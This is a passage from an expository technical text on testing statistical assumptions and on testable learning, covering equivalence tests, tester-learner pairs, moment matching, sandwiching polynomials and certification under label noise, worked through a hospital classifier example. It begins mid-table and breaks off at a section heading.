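| Heavy-tailed (t with 3 degrees of freedom) | 58.7% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
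| Exponential | 66.1% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Skew normal | 91.3% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

The t-test does badly on heavy-tailed data and the rank test does badly on exponential data, so neither is safe to use every time. The combined procedure also does badly on exponential data, because its normality test usually detects the violation and the procedure then switches to the rank test, the weaker method for such data. The analysts needed to know which method would work better, and a normality test doesn't measure that.

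Shamsudheen and Hennig prove that testing the assumption first can give more power than always using either method, for some mix of datasets that satisfy the assumption and datasets that violate it. The result requires the standard method to be better when the assumption holds and the alternative to be better when it fails. The preliminary test must also distinguish the two situations to some extent, and its result must be nearly independent of the results of both main tests. When half the datasets are normal, a quarter heavy-tailed and a quarter skew normal, the combined procedure has 87.5% power, compared with 87.0% for the rank test alone and 83.6% for the t-test alone. Its advantage over the rank test is small and comes with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

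These conditions help explain the mixed results in the reviewed research. Welch's version of the t-test allows for unequal variances and loses almost nothing when the variances are equal, so there is little reason to test the variances first. In crossover trials, each patient receives two treatments in turn. A once-popular procedure tested whether the first treatment's effect carried over into the second period and, if the test found carry-over, discarded the second period's data. Freeman showed in 1989 that this test depended so strongly on the same data as the main comparison that false alarms increased whether or not there was any carry-over. But King and Giles found in 1984 that testing first worked well for regression errors that may be correlated over time. Their combined procedure performed about as well as the better method in each situation.

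### Equivalence tests

An ordinary test presumes that the assumption holds unless the data show otherwise, so a violated assumption is more likely to pass when the sample is small. An equivalence test instead starts from the null hypothesis that the violation is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance, and the assumption passes only if the data reject that hypothesis.

The hospital can use one to check a single measurement for drift. As before, the analysts split the 10,000 records by date and compare the averages of the two halves. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations. The analysts need to choose the margin based on how much harm a shift of that size could do. If the measurements are independent standard Gaussians, shifting one by 0.1 changes the share of patients that any rule of the hospital's kind flags by at most 4 percentage points.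 Suppose the hospital can accept that change and sets the margin at 0.1.

The analysts then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. They can reject a drift of 0.1 or more if the observed difference is below 0.1 − 1.645 × 0.02, which is about 0.067. They can reject a drift of −0.1 or less if it is above −0.067. The measurement passes if they can reject both drifts, so the observed difference must lie between −0.067 and 0.067.

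Suppose the observed difference is 0.05. The ordinary test rejects the assumption of no drift, because 0.05 exceeds its cutoff of 0.039, but the equivalence test passes, so the drift is probably real but too small to matter. With only 200 records in each half, the standard error is 0.1. The ordinary test then accepts the assumption of no drift at the same observed difference, and would accept it 83% of the time even if the true drift were 0.1. The equivalence test can't pass for any observed difference, because 1.645 standard errors is more than the margin.

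With 5,000 records in each half, the measurement passes 99.9% of the time if there is no drift, 80% of the time if the drift is 0.05, and at most 5% of the time if the drift is 0.1 or more. If half of all cases have a drift of at least 0.1 and the rest have none, at most about 5% of the cases that pass violate the assumption. That share was 42% in the example at the start of this section.

The analysts can test each of the 20 measurements at the 5% level without adjustment if they require all 20 to pass, because they would wrongly clear the set only if a measurement outside the margin passed its test. But small shifts add up, and if all 20 averages rose by 0.1, a rule that weights the measurements equally would flag 17 percentage points more patients. Drift in anything other than the averages needs its own test and margin.

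Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, also set an acceptable level of violation, for parallel trends. Their test passes whenever the estimated violation is below that level, so it is not an equivalence test, and a true violation at the level passes about half the time. They assume that if the earlier violations are acceptable, later ones will be no worse, and they widen the confidence interval to cover the largest bias this allows. Under mild conditions, the interval is valid in large samples, even when only datasets that pass the test are considered. They apply the method to three outcomes of a local government reform in Vietnam. Two pass. For the third, the presence of agricultural centres, they do not report an effect estimate because the earlier trends differ too much.

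No test of earlier data can verify the assumption that later violations will be no worse than earlier ones. The documentation for a difference-in-differences package on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, makes this point about parallel trends, which can hold in every period before treatment and still fail afterward.

### Separating the test from the inference, or analysing them together

Analysts with plenty of data can test the assumption on some records and draw their conclusions from others. If the two sets are independent, the selection effect disappears. In the example with the two wings, splitting the patients at random would reduce the bias after a pass from 0.24 days back to 0.20. But with half as many patients, the test would detect the trend only 29% of the time, so more violations would pass. Splitting also doesn't remove noise that the two halves share, such as an outbreak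 that affects the whole east wing in the year before the visits.

When data are scarce, analysts can treat the test and the method that follows as one procedure and work out its error rates. They must decide in advance what to do after a pass and after a rejection. They can then simulate the whole procedure under plausible violations of the assumption, or adjust its critical values. If patients were randomly assigned to a treatment, analysts can shuffle the treatment labels, repeat every step including the preliminary test, and compare the real result with the shuffled ones. Campbell and Dean did this for survival data, and according to Shamsudheen and Hennig it brought the false-alarm rate back to its nominal level. Doko Tchatoka and Wang (2020), in *Uniform Inference after Pretesting for Exogeneity*, seek valid inference after the Hausman test, where the standard critical values fail. Testable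 learning also analyses the test and the learner together.

### Sensitivity analysis

Analysts can also report how large a violation would overturn their conclusion, even when no test can check the assumption. Suppose the two-wing comparison shows that follow-up visits reduce readmissions by 0.50 days, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.70. If readmissions in the east wing were already falling by 0.30 days a year relative to the west wing, the interval would extend to zero. If the earlier trend was a fall of 0.05 days a year, it would have had to become six times as steep to overturn the result. Roth recommends a method he developed with Rambachan that makes this comparison and accounts for uncertainty about the earlier trend.

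The same approach applies to the hospital's classifier. With 10,000 independent held-out cases and an observed error of 8%, the upper end of the 95% interval was 9.4%. If the hospital can tolerate a 12% error rate, its conclusion holds as long as new guidance reverses the correct decision for no more than 2.6% of patients and the mix of patients stays the same. The analysts can't detect this reversal from unlabelled inputs, but clinicians who have read the guidance may be able to estimate how many patients it affects.

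When independence is in doubt, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) recommends repeating the analysis with a slightly more general model that includes independence as a special case. The doubt matters little unless confidence in the software drops, which would show that the original claim depended on independence. Suppose the hospital claims that the classifier's error is below 10%. With an observed error of 8%, the margin can be at most 2 percentage points, which takes about 4,600 independent cases. The claim is still supported if each patient contributes two near-identical records to the 10,000, but not if each contributes three.

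## Testing the input distribution together with the learner

Simulating a test along with the method that follows it gives error rates only for the violations that someone thought to simulate. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan ask for a proof that covers every input distribution. They design a test and a learning algorithm together, as a tester-learner pair, and require two things of it:

- Soundness, which they call composability: whatever distribution the data come from, the test is unlikely to accept while the learner's error exceeds opt + ε.
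- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the test probably accepts.

Either condition is trivial alone, since a test that always rejects is sound and a test that always accepts is complete. In the formal definition, the test must accept data from the assumed distribution at least 3/4 of the time. If it accepts data from some distribution at least 1/4 of the time, the learner must be likely to succeed on that distribution. The exact fractions don't matter, because running the test 25 times on fresh data and taking a majority vote raises an acceptance rate of at least 3/4 to more than 99% and lowers any rate below 1/4 to less than 1%.

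A pass gives the lower bound on opt that held-out error could not. In the earlier example with a held-out error of 0.25, the hospital could pay for its new blood test after a pass, knowing that no linear rule on the existing 20 measurements errs on much less than 24% of cases. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* describes the output of an accepted run as a hypothesis plus a certificate that its error is near-optimal. The certificate still depends on the assumption that the records are independent draws from one population.

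### Why this is cheaper than testing for a Gaussian

The definition requires the test to accept Gaussian inputs and to reject inputs on which the learner fails. For any other distribution, the test may accept or reject.

A test of the Gaussian assumption itself fails to detect that inputs drawn from a list of a trillion Gaussian points are not Gaussian. A tester-learner pair may accept these inputs because the learner works on them. The pair only has to distinguish inputs on which the learner fails from Gaussian inputs, using a sample of manageable size.

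The drawback is that the conclusion covers only one learner. A pass doesn't show that the analysts can safely use the accepted records for something else that assumes a Gaussian distribution, such as simulating future patients. A rejection leaves the learner without a certificate on these data, though the learner may still have succeeded.

### The algorithm for linear rules

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main example is the class of halfspaces under standard Gaussian inputs. Their test first checks for extreme readings, using a cutoff that Gaussian readings almost never exceed. If too many readings of any one measurement exceed the cutoff, the test rejects. Otherwise, it discards the few patients whose readings exceed it. Without this step, a single reading of 1,000 among 10,000 records would add 100 million to the average fourth power. If the true distribution had heavy enough tails, the average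 fourth power over the whole distribution might be infinite.

The test then computes the data's moments up to a chosen degree, which are the averages of every product of measurements with at most that many factors. Under a standard Gaussian, a moment is zero if any measurement appears an odd number of times. Otherwise, each squared measurement contributes a factor of 1, each fourth power a factor of 3 and each sixth power a factor of 15. For two measurements x and y, x²y² should therefore average 1, x⁴ should average 3, and x³y should average 0. The test rejects if any moment differs from its Gaussian value by more than a small tolerance.

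If all the moments pass, the learner codes the labels as +1 and −1 and finds the polynomial in the 20 measurements whose values have the smallest average absolute difference from the labels. It then chooses a cutoff and flags every patient for whom the polynomial's value exceeds the cutoff.

This learner's error is close to that of the best linear rule whenever some polynomial of the permitted degree closely approximates that rule. Suppose the best linear rule errs on 5% of patients, and some such polynomial differs from it by 0.02 on average. Each mistake puts the rule at distance 2 from the label, so the rule's average distance from the labels is 0.10 and the polynomial's is at most 0.12. The fitted polynomial is at least as close to the labels on average. If the cutoff is drawn at random between −1 and 1, a patient's chance of being on the wrong side of it is at most half the distance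 between the fitted polynomial's value and the label, so the average error over all cutoffs is at most 6%. At least one cutoff therefore has an error of at most 6%, and the learner can find it by trying cutoffs on the training records, provided there are enough records for the result to carry over to new patients.

The test doesn't use the labels, so the hospital could run it on unlabelled records and pay clinicians for labels only if the inputs pass.

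### Why matching moments is enough

A linear rule jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, which a polynomial can't do. Over a bounded range of totals, a polynomial can stay close to the rule except in a narrow window around the boundary, and this window shrinks as the degree rises. Outside that range, the polynomial grows without limit. A polynomial is therefore a good approximation on average if few patients fall in the window and very few lie far outside the range.

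The first condition, anti-concentration, is that for any weighted sum of the measurements (with weights whose squares add up to 1), the share of patients whose sum falls in an interval of width ε is at most a constant times ε. The second, concentration, limits how often the sum takes very large values. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that both conditions hold for every choice of weights if the data match enough of the Gaussian's moments.

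The moments cover every choice of weights because a power of a weighted sum expands into products of measurements. For example, the fourth power of (x + y)/√2 is (x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² + 4xy³ + y⁴)/4. If each product has its Gaussian average, the fourth power averages (3 + 0 + 6 + 0 + 3)/4 = 3, the same as the fourth power of a single Gaussian measurement.

Checking the measurements one at a time would miss some violations. Suppose y always has the same size as x, but a coin toss decides its sign. Both measurements are then Gaussian and uncorrelated, but x + y is zero for half of all patients, so anti-concentration fails. The degree-four moments reveal this, because x²y² averages 3 instead of 1.

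Higher degrees are necessary because a distribution can match the Gaussian's low moments without being Gaussian. Suppose every measurement independently takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. The mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the fourth power averages 3, so all the moments agree with the Gaussian's up to degree five. Yet the rule that flags positive values of the first measurement flags 17% of patients, compared with 50% under a Gaussian. The difference in moments first appears in the sixth power, which averages 9 instead of 15.

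Rubinfeld and Vasilyan derive anti-concentration from moments by using a polynomial to approximate a box function, which is 1 on a short interval and 0 elsewhere. The moments determine the polynomial's average, which limits the share of patients in the interval. This requires moments up to degree roughly 1/ε⁴, so the tester and learner together take time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best ordinary learner for the same problem takes time d^Õ(1/ε²).

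### Sandwiching polynomials

Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, closed this gap by using a stronger kind of approximation, sandwiching polynomials. A rule has sandwiching polynomials if one polynomial is never below it, another is never above it, and both are within ε of it on average under the assumed distribution.

The upper polynomial in a sandwich limits how often a rule can output 1. For example, one rule outputs 1 if a reading x is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. The polynomial ((x + 0.5)/2.5)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever x is at least 2, so it is never below the rule. Its average depends only on the mean and variance of x, and is 1.25/6.25, or 0.2, for any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. No such distribution can therefore have more than 20% of its readings at 2 or above. If the moments match the Gaussian's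 up to degree four, a better polynomial lowers this limit to 10.5%. The Gaussian itself has 2.3% of its readings at 2 or above, and matching moments to higher degrees brings the limit closer to that figure.

An ordinary approximating polynomial lacks this guarantee because it is close to the rule only on average under the Gaussian. It may be far off where Gaussian data are rare, and real data may cluster there. The gap between a sandwich's upper and lower polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the average gap is small under the Gaussian and the data match the Gaussian's moments closely enough, it is also small on the data. The rule always lies between the two polynomials, so both still approximate it well on the data, and the learner's proof still holds.

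Gollakota and colleagues also prove the converse. If a rule has nearly the same average under the assumed distribution as under every distribution with nearly the same moments, then it has sandwiching polynomials with small coefficients. The size of the coefficients matters because any error in a moment is multiplied by that moment's coefficient, so the tolerances have to be small.

For linear rules, comparing the averages of sine and cosine waves under the two distributions avoids the need for the box function. Each wave is a power series, and the averages of its terms are moments. If k moments match closely enough, the waves have nearly the same averages up to a frequency of about √k, so the two distributions can differ noticeably only in details finer than about 1/√k. Matching to within ε therefore takes about 1/ε² moments, and the running time falls to d^Õ(1/ε²). This equals the best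 known time for ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces under a Gaussian, so the test adds no significant running time in this setting. It also matches known lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages.

The method also works for rules that combine a constant number of halfspaces, and for other input distributions that are anti-concentrated in every direction and have tails that fall off fast enough. The analysts must still specify one distribution and know its moments. Gollakota and colleagues leave open whether a test can work without those moments.

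*Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) later lowered the degree for more complicated rules. For rules such as "flag the patient if all k of these weighted sums are positive", with ε = 0.1 and Gaussian inputs, the degree falls from the order of k⁶ to about k³. For arbitrary combinations of k halfspaces, it falls from exponential in k to about k⁵. The proof replaces the sharp boundary with two gradual slopes, one just outside the flagged region and one just inside, and then approximates the slopes by polynomials. This works if few patients lie near the boundary and the rule depends on only a few weighted sums.

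Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, settle for an error of at most (1 + c)·opt + ε. If the best rule errs on 4% of patients and c is 0.5, the limit is 6% + ε. With this looser limit, the power of d in the running time for combinations of k halfspaces depends on k and c but not on ε. Their test must also accept any distribution that is smooth with respect to the Gaussian, meaning that events rare enough under the Gaussian remain rare. Suppose a hospital keeps records only for patients who meet some admission rule, and half of a Gaussian population meets it. No event is more than twice as common in the records as in the population, however complicated the rule, so the distribution of the records is smooth in this sense. The algorithm divides the space into thin strips. Within each strip, a few weighted sums hardly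 vary, and in the remaining directions the data approximately match the Gaussian's low-degree moments.

### What the test would cost the hospital

These running times are polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but the exponents are very large. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formula sets the highest degree at (1/ε⁴)·ln⁴(1/ε), which is about 281,000 when ε = 0.1. With 20 measurements, there are about 4 × 10^90 moments up to that degree. Even this degree may not be high enough for an excess error of 0.1, because their theorem assumes that 1/ε is larger than some unspecified constant and bounds the excess error by a constant times ε, not by ε itself.

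The improved exponent doesn't make the method practical either. A classical inequality of Chebyshev and Markov gives the largest share of readings that can be exactly zero when a distribution matches the Gaussian's moments up to a given degree. This share is 2/3 at degree four and falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the degree. For a linear rule like the hospital's, the moments must match up to at least degree 76 to guarantee that the flagged share is within 10 percentage points of the Gaussian's. With 20 measurements, that means checking about 2 × 10^20 moments, even if they all match exactly.

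The hospital could compute the 10,625 moments up to degree four, but it couldn't estimate them as precisely as the theorem requires. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tolerance for moments up to degree k is 1/(2d^k), which is about 0.000003 for d = 20 and k = 4. In 10,000 Gaussian records, the average fourth power of one measurement has a standard error of 0.1. Reducing that to the tolerance would take about 10 trillion records.

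The analysts can still use a degree-four check as a specification test. They would simulate many Gaussian archives of 10,000 records, record the largest deviation among the 10,625 moments in each, and reject the Gaussian assumption if the real archive's largest deviation exceeds that of 95% of the simulated ones. A rejection is then evidence against the assumption, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The check would easily detect the pair of measurements that differ only in sign. It would have almost no power against the three-valued readings, whose moments match up to degree five, so a pass certifies nothing about the learner. The learner might still do well on such readings, but the proof no longer covers them.

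### When testing costs far more than learning

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also show that some fast learners have no fast test. One example is the class of convex sets, where a rule flags a region that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Under Gaussian inputs, a known algorithm learns these rules agnostically in time d^Õ(√d/ε⁴), but every tester-learner pair takes time 2^Ω(d). Another example is the class of monotone rules over d uniform yes/no features, where the learner takes time 2^Õ(√d/ε²) and every tester-learner pair again takes 2^Ω(d). If we ignore constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε, the learner takes about 2^10 (a thousand) steps for 100 features and the pair takes about 2^100 (10^30).

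The proof for convex sets starts from another list of Gaussian points. Suppose the list holds a million points drawn from a 100-dimensional Gaussian, and each patient is a random choice from it. In so many dimensions, almost certainly no point lies in the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex set that contains them. A point could lie in that hull only if another point were on the far side of the flat boundary that passes through it at right angles to the line from the origin. Another random point lies there with an average probability below 2^(−50), so the chance that this happens for any pair on the list is below one in a thousand.

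We toss a coin for each point on the list, and the true rule flags the convex hull of the points that came up heads. The hull contains all the heads and none of the tails, so a convex rule labels every patient correctly and opt is zero, even though the labels came from coin tosses.

A tester-learner pair that draws 100 of these patients will probably get 100 different points with random labels. Truly Gaussian inputs with pure noise for labels would produce exactly the same kind of sample. In that case the test has to accept, because the inputs satisfy the assumption, and no learner can do better than 50% error. The test must therefore usually accept the list too. But on the list, the learner has to come within ε of a perfect rule, and it has no information about the labels of the 999,900 points that weren't drawn.

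The tester and learner can avoid this problem only by seeing enough patients for points to repeat, which takes about as many patients as the square root of the list's length. The list can be exponentially long in d before points stop sticking out, so the number of patients must also be exponential in d. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's full proof allows longer lists by discarding a small fraction of points that do not stick out. It also covers tests that use the labels.

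The result surprised them, because the ordinary learner for convex sets also fits low-degree polynomials, and checking low-degree moments had worked for halfspaces. Convex sets have good polynomial approximations under a Gaussian, but in general they lack low-degree sandwiching polynomials with small coefficients, since these would give a faster tester-learner pair than the lower bound allows. The difficulty comes from regions that depend on all the features. For convex regions that depend on only k weighted sums of the features, Klivans and colleagues obtain sandwiching polynomials whose degree is about k⁵ at ε = 0.1.

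Gollakota and colleagues turned the same idea into a general measure of how many samples testable learning needs. The Rademacher complexity of a class at sample size m measures how well its rules can fit random labels. For m random inputs labeled by coin toss, it is the average of the largest gap, in either direction, between the share of labels a rule in the class gets right and the share it gets wrong. If the complexity is at most ε/5 at sample size m, then m samples plus a constant times 1/ε² are enough for testable learning. If it is at least 5ε at sample size M, testable learning needs at least on the order of √M samples. Convex sets can fit coin-toss labels perfectly on a million points in 100 dimensions, so testable learning of convex sets with ε = 0.1 needs at least about 1,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

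Rademacher complexity also determines whether uniform convergence holds. A learner that has to certify its result needs uniform convergence to succeed, while an ordinary learner that can rely on the Gaussian assumption sometimes succeeds without it, for example on convex sets.

A guarantee can thus hold with much less data than it takes to certify it. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, give a simple example with no label noise. Suppose there are a million possible patient patterns, and the analysts know that all but at most 1,000 have the same label, but not which label. If patients are spread evenly over the patterns, one labelled patient almost always reveals the common label, and predicting it for everyone gives an error of at most 0.1%. If real patients cluster on the exceptional patterns, the same rule could be wrong about most of them. A uniformity test on unlabelled records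 can rule this out, but it needs on the order of √1,000,000 = 1,000 records. With fewer, the rule may still be very accurate, but nobody can show that from the inputs.

### Comparing distributions through a limited class of rules

Comparing moments is one way to check that a class of rules behaves on the data as it would under the reference distribution. Fooling distance measures this directly. It is the largest difference, over all rules in the class, between a rule's probability of giving a positive label under the data distribution and under the reference distribution. Bun and colleagues study tests that must accept if the data follow the reference distribution and reject if the fooling distance exceeds ε.

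The sample bound based on VC dimension holds for every reference distribution. Bun and colleagues sharpen it with the Rademacher complexity of the class under one particular distribution. If this complexity is at most ε/16 at sample size m, then m samples plus a term on the order of 1/ε² are enough. If it is above 4ε at sample size m, every such test needs at least on the order of √m samples. These bounds cover the number of samples but not the running time, and the obvious test compares the two probabilities for every rule in the class.

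They also show that anyone with a tester-learner pair can use it to test fooling distance. The analysts label all the real records 1, generate an equal number of Gaussian records labeled 0, and run the pair on the mixture. The best rule in the class can tell the two groups apart with an error of one half minus half the fooling distance, so a fooling distance of 0.2 gives an error of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the pair rejects the mixture, the real records can't be Gaussian. If it accepts and its classifier's error on fresh records is close to one half, the fooling distance must be small.

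Practitioners often compare two samples by training an ordinary classifier on such a mixture, but an error near one half can mean either that no rule in the class separates the groups or that the learner missed one. With the three-valued readings, some linear rule has an error of about 33%. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear classifier, wouldn't find it, because real and simulated measurements have the same averages, so its best fit gives every measurement a weight of zero. The tester-learner pair rules out the possibility that the learner missed a rule that separates the groups.

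A hospital that buys its classifier can also use fooling distance. Suppose a vendor claims that no rule in some class does much better than the one it is selling. In Bun and colleagues' protocol, the vendor supplies the rule and a full description of the distribution of patients and labels. The hospital uses its own records to check whether every rule in the class has nearly the same error under the description as in reality. If so, it can compute the lowest error in the class from the description and compare it with the error of the vendor's rule. A false description that would make a bad rule look good fails the check. For rules that flag patients when one measurement falls in any of k intervals, the hospital needs on the order of √k/ε² labelled records, whereas learning such a rule takes a number proportional to k. Bun and colleagues count only the hospital's samples, and don't try to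 keep the description short or the computation fast.

### Asking for labels on chosen inputs

Analysts can sometimes make up a patient's measurements and ask an expert for the correct decision. Theorists call these questions membership queries. They greatly speed up some learning problems when the input distribution is known. For example, suppose the label depends on only k of d uniform yes/no features. A learner with queries takes poly(d) · 2^O(k) time. Statistical-query algorithms that use only random examples need d^Ω(k) time, and many researchers believe that no method based on random examples does much better.

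Lange and Qiao prove in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that this advantage disappears for testable learners. A testable learner with queries can be at most polynomially faster than the best ordinary learner that uses random examples and may assume the input distribution without testing it.

The proof uses refutation, the task of deciding whether the labels in a sample follow some rule in the class or are coin tosses. Suppose someone has a fast testable learner that makes queries, but she has only a fixed sample of uniform inputs with labels. She answers each query with a coin toss and remembers the answer. She also tosses a coin for each record in the sample and keeps the record only if its label matches the toss.

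If the labels are random coin tosses, the surviving inputs are still uniform, so the learner has to accept them. Its rule will be wrong about half the time on fresh surviving records. If the labels follow a rule in the class, that rule is correct on every surviving record. The learner must either reject, because the filtering has distorted the inputs, or output a rule with low error. A rejection or a low error points to a real rule, and an error near one half points to noise. This procedure solves the refutation problem without asking for any real labels. Earlier work shows how to turn a fast refuter into a fast ordinary learner, so if ordinary learning from examples is slow, testable learning with queries must be slow too.

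The theorem compares testable learning with queries to ordinary learning, and leaves open whether testable learning can be faster with queries than with random examples alone. For monotone rules, ordinary learning takes about 2^√d and testable learning from random examples takes 2^Ω(d), so testable learning with queries might still fall somewhere in between. Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries give at most a polynomial speedup here as well.

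Bun and colleagues use queries to obtain a proper learner, one whose output belongs to the class itself. The earlier learner for halfspaces is improper because it outputs a polynomial. At degree four, the hospital's classifier would have 10,625 weights besides the constant, instead of 20 that a clinician could read. With queries, the analysts can generate Gaussian patients, ask for their labels, and run an existing proper learner on them. They then use a fooling-distance test to check that the errors of linear rules on these patients carry over to real ones. The running time is d^O(1/ε²) + 2^poly(1/ε), which depends on d in the same way as testable learning without queries. The result is consistent with Lange and Qiao's limit because the queries change the form of the output without making learning faster.

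If no expert is available to answer queries, the analysts can run the improper learner first and use its polynomial to answer the proper learner's queries. The polynomial errs on at most opt + ε of patients, so the best linear rule disagrees with it on at most 2·opt + ε. The proper learner finds a linear rule that disagrees with the polynomial only slightly more often than that. Adding the polynomial's own errors bounds this rule's error at about 3·opt plus a small multiple of ε. If the best linear rule errs on 5% of patients, the certified error bound is about 15% for the readable classifier and about 5% for the polynomial.

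## Extending the test to label noise, small violations and property checks

The tester-learner pairs for linear rules allow the labels to be wrong in any way, which is why they take time d^Õ(1/ε²). Polynomial-time methods exist, but they guarantee only an error of at most a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. If the label errors follow a milder pattern, a fast method can reach error opt + ε, but its guarantee then depends on an assumption about the noise as well as one about the inputs.

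### Three assumptions about wrong labels

Under random classification noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong, as when a clerk mistypes one label in ten regardless of the patient. Under Massart noise, this probability can vary between patients but stays below a fixed limit. For example, clinicians might misjudge 2% of clear cases and 30% of borderline ones. Adversarial noise has no required pattern, so it can include systematic errors, such as clinicians always mislabeling one kind of patient.

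The analysts can't test the first two assumptions directly. They would need to know how often labels are wrong for each possible set of measurements, but no two patients have the same measurements. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that tests only what the learner needs. The procedure probably accepts if the inputs are Gaussian and the noise is Massart with a limit below one half. If it accepts, the rule it returns almost certainly has an error of at most opt + ε, whatever the inputs and labels are. The result covers rules like the hospital's, which flag a patient when a weighted sum is positive.

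### Certifying that no other linear rule does better

The procedure first runs an existing learner for Massart noise to get a candidate rule. Another linear rule disagrees with the candidate only on patients in the two opposite wedges between their boundaries. If the inputs are Gaussian and the boundaries are 18 degrees apart, the wedges contain 18/180, or 10%, of all patients.

Suppose the candidate errs on 30% of patients, and the wedges hold 10% of patients. If the candidate also errs on 30% of those in the wedges, the rival corrects mistakes on 3% of all patients and adds new ones on 7%, so its error is 34%. But if the candidate errs on 70% of the patients in the wedges, the rival's error is 26%. To certify the candidate, the analysts must show that no rival's wedges contain so many of the candidate's mistakes.

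In general, the candidate's error minus the rival's is 2b − w, where w is the share of all patients who are in the wedges and b is the share who are in the wedges and misclassified by the candidate. Approximate values are enough. If w is at least 8% instead of 10%, and b is at most 3.6% instead of 3%, the difference is still negative.

Goel and colleagues avoid checking rivals one at a time, which would take time exponential in d, by cutting the space into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary. Within a strip, the candidate's weighted sum hardly varies, so a rival's output depends almost entirely on whether one other weighted sum, at right angles to the first, exceeds a cutoff. The part of the wedge inside a strip is therefore roughly a halfspace, which has low-degree sandwiching polynomials. If the averages of products of measurements within each strip are close to their Gaussian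 values, every rival's wedges must contain about the expected share of patients.

With ε = 0.05, the algorithm uses about 154 strips, which reach 3.8 standard deviations on either side of the boundary, and treats the two tails separately. The degree of the products doesn't depend on d or ε, but it grows quickly as the noise limit approaches one half. For the 20% tolerance in the example, the degree is at least 625, so with 20 measurements there are about 5 × 10^37 averages per strip. The running time is polynomial for any fixed noise limit below one half, but the hospital couldn't run the algorithm as published.

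The procedure must also bound how many mistakes the candidate makes in the wedges. Under random classification noise, if the candidate is the true rule, the patients it misclassifies are a random sample of all patients, so the analysts can run the same strip test on them. Under Massart noise, the misclassified patients are not a random sample, because borderline patients may have more wrong labels than others.

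Goel and colleagues solve this by describing Massart noise in two steps. First, each label is flipped with the maximum probability, say 30%. An adversary then corrects any flipped labels it chooses. The points whose labels remain wrong are a subset of a Gaussian sample, so the test has to accept every such subset.

The test checks only upper limits. For every polynomial p of a fixed degree, the total of p² over the misclassified patients in a strip must not be much larger than a Gaussian sample would give. A standard matrix calculation checks all the polynomials at once. Removing patients can only lower the total, because squares are never negative. Comparing averages with their Gaussian values wouldn't work here, because removing patients can move an average in either direction.

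An accepted rule is within ε of the best linear rule on the records themselves, even if the records are not independent. Extending that conclusion to new patients requires independence. Acceptance also doesn't show that the noise is Massart. The test can accept even if clinicians consistently missed one kind of patient, as long as those errors don't make another linear rule fit the recorded labels better.

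### When labels are close to coin tosses

If every label is a coin toss, learning is trivial, because every rule errs on half of all patients and any output is optimal. But it is hard to certify that an output is optimal, because the analysts would have to show that no linear rule has an error noticeably below one half, and some rules with such an error produce labels that no known fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses.

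Suppose a fast tester-learner pair had to accept Gaussian inputs with coin-toss labels and guaranteed an error of at most opt + 0.05 whenever it accepted. Its rule would have 50% error on the coin-toss labels. If a hidden linear rule instead predicted the labels with 40% error, the pair would have to reject or output a rule with at most 45% error. Checking whether the pair rejected and, if not, measuring its rule's error on fresh cases would therefore distinguish the two situations. Researchers believe that distinguishing them takes far longer than polynomial time. Part of the evidence comes from learning with errors, a problem on which much of modern cryptography relies.

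The table compares running times for linear rules on Gaussian inputs.

| Label noise | Time to learn if the assumptions are taken on trust | Time to learn and certify |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, with a fixed limit below 1/2 | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Massart, with rates up to 1/2 | d^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε) | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Every label a coin toss | None, since any rule is optimal | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
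| Adversarial | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε²) |

For statistical-query algorithms, the exponent of order 1/ε² is unavoidable wherever it appears in the table.

### Rules that flag few patients

Under a Gaussian distribution, a rule with a cutoff of zero, like the hospital's, flags exactly half of all patients. If only one patient in a thousand needs follow-up, the rule needs a different cutoff. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* extends the certificate to rules with nonzero cutoffs. The running time depends on γ, the share of patients who get the rarer of the two answers. For a fixed noise limit, it is d raised to some power of the smaller of log(1/γ) and log(1/ε), times a polynomial in 1/ε. This is more than polynomial, but learners that use only statistical queries need this kind of time even if they don't test the assumptions.

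Rare answers are difficult because the sandwiching polynomials must have error that is small relative to γ. With the usual approximation, their degree is on the order of 1/γ², or a million for a rule that flags one patient in a thousand. The paper constructs polynomials whose error is proportional to the probability they approximate, which reduces the degree to about 5,000, ignoring constants.

The algorithm again cuts the space into strips and runs three tests. The first two check that each strip contains the right share of patients and that the low-degree moments within it are close to their Gaussian values. The third checks whether the candidate errs too often on any of a set of patient groups. If labels are wrong at most 30% of the time, a correct rule should match the labels of at least 70% of the patients in any group. The groups tested are defined by squared polynomials, which give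 each patient a weight instead of including or excluding them.

The problem again gets harder as noise approaches one half, because the exponent of d grows like 1/β², where β is one minus twice the noise limit. Raising the limit from 30% to 45% multiplies 1/β² by 16. The paper proves that statistical-query algorithms can't avoid this dependence when they have to certify their result.

### Running the cheap method first

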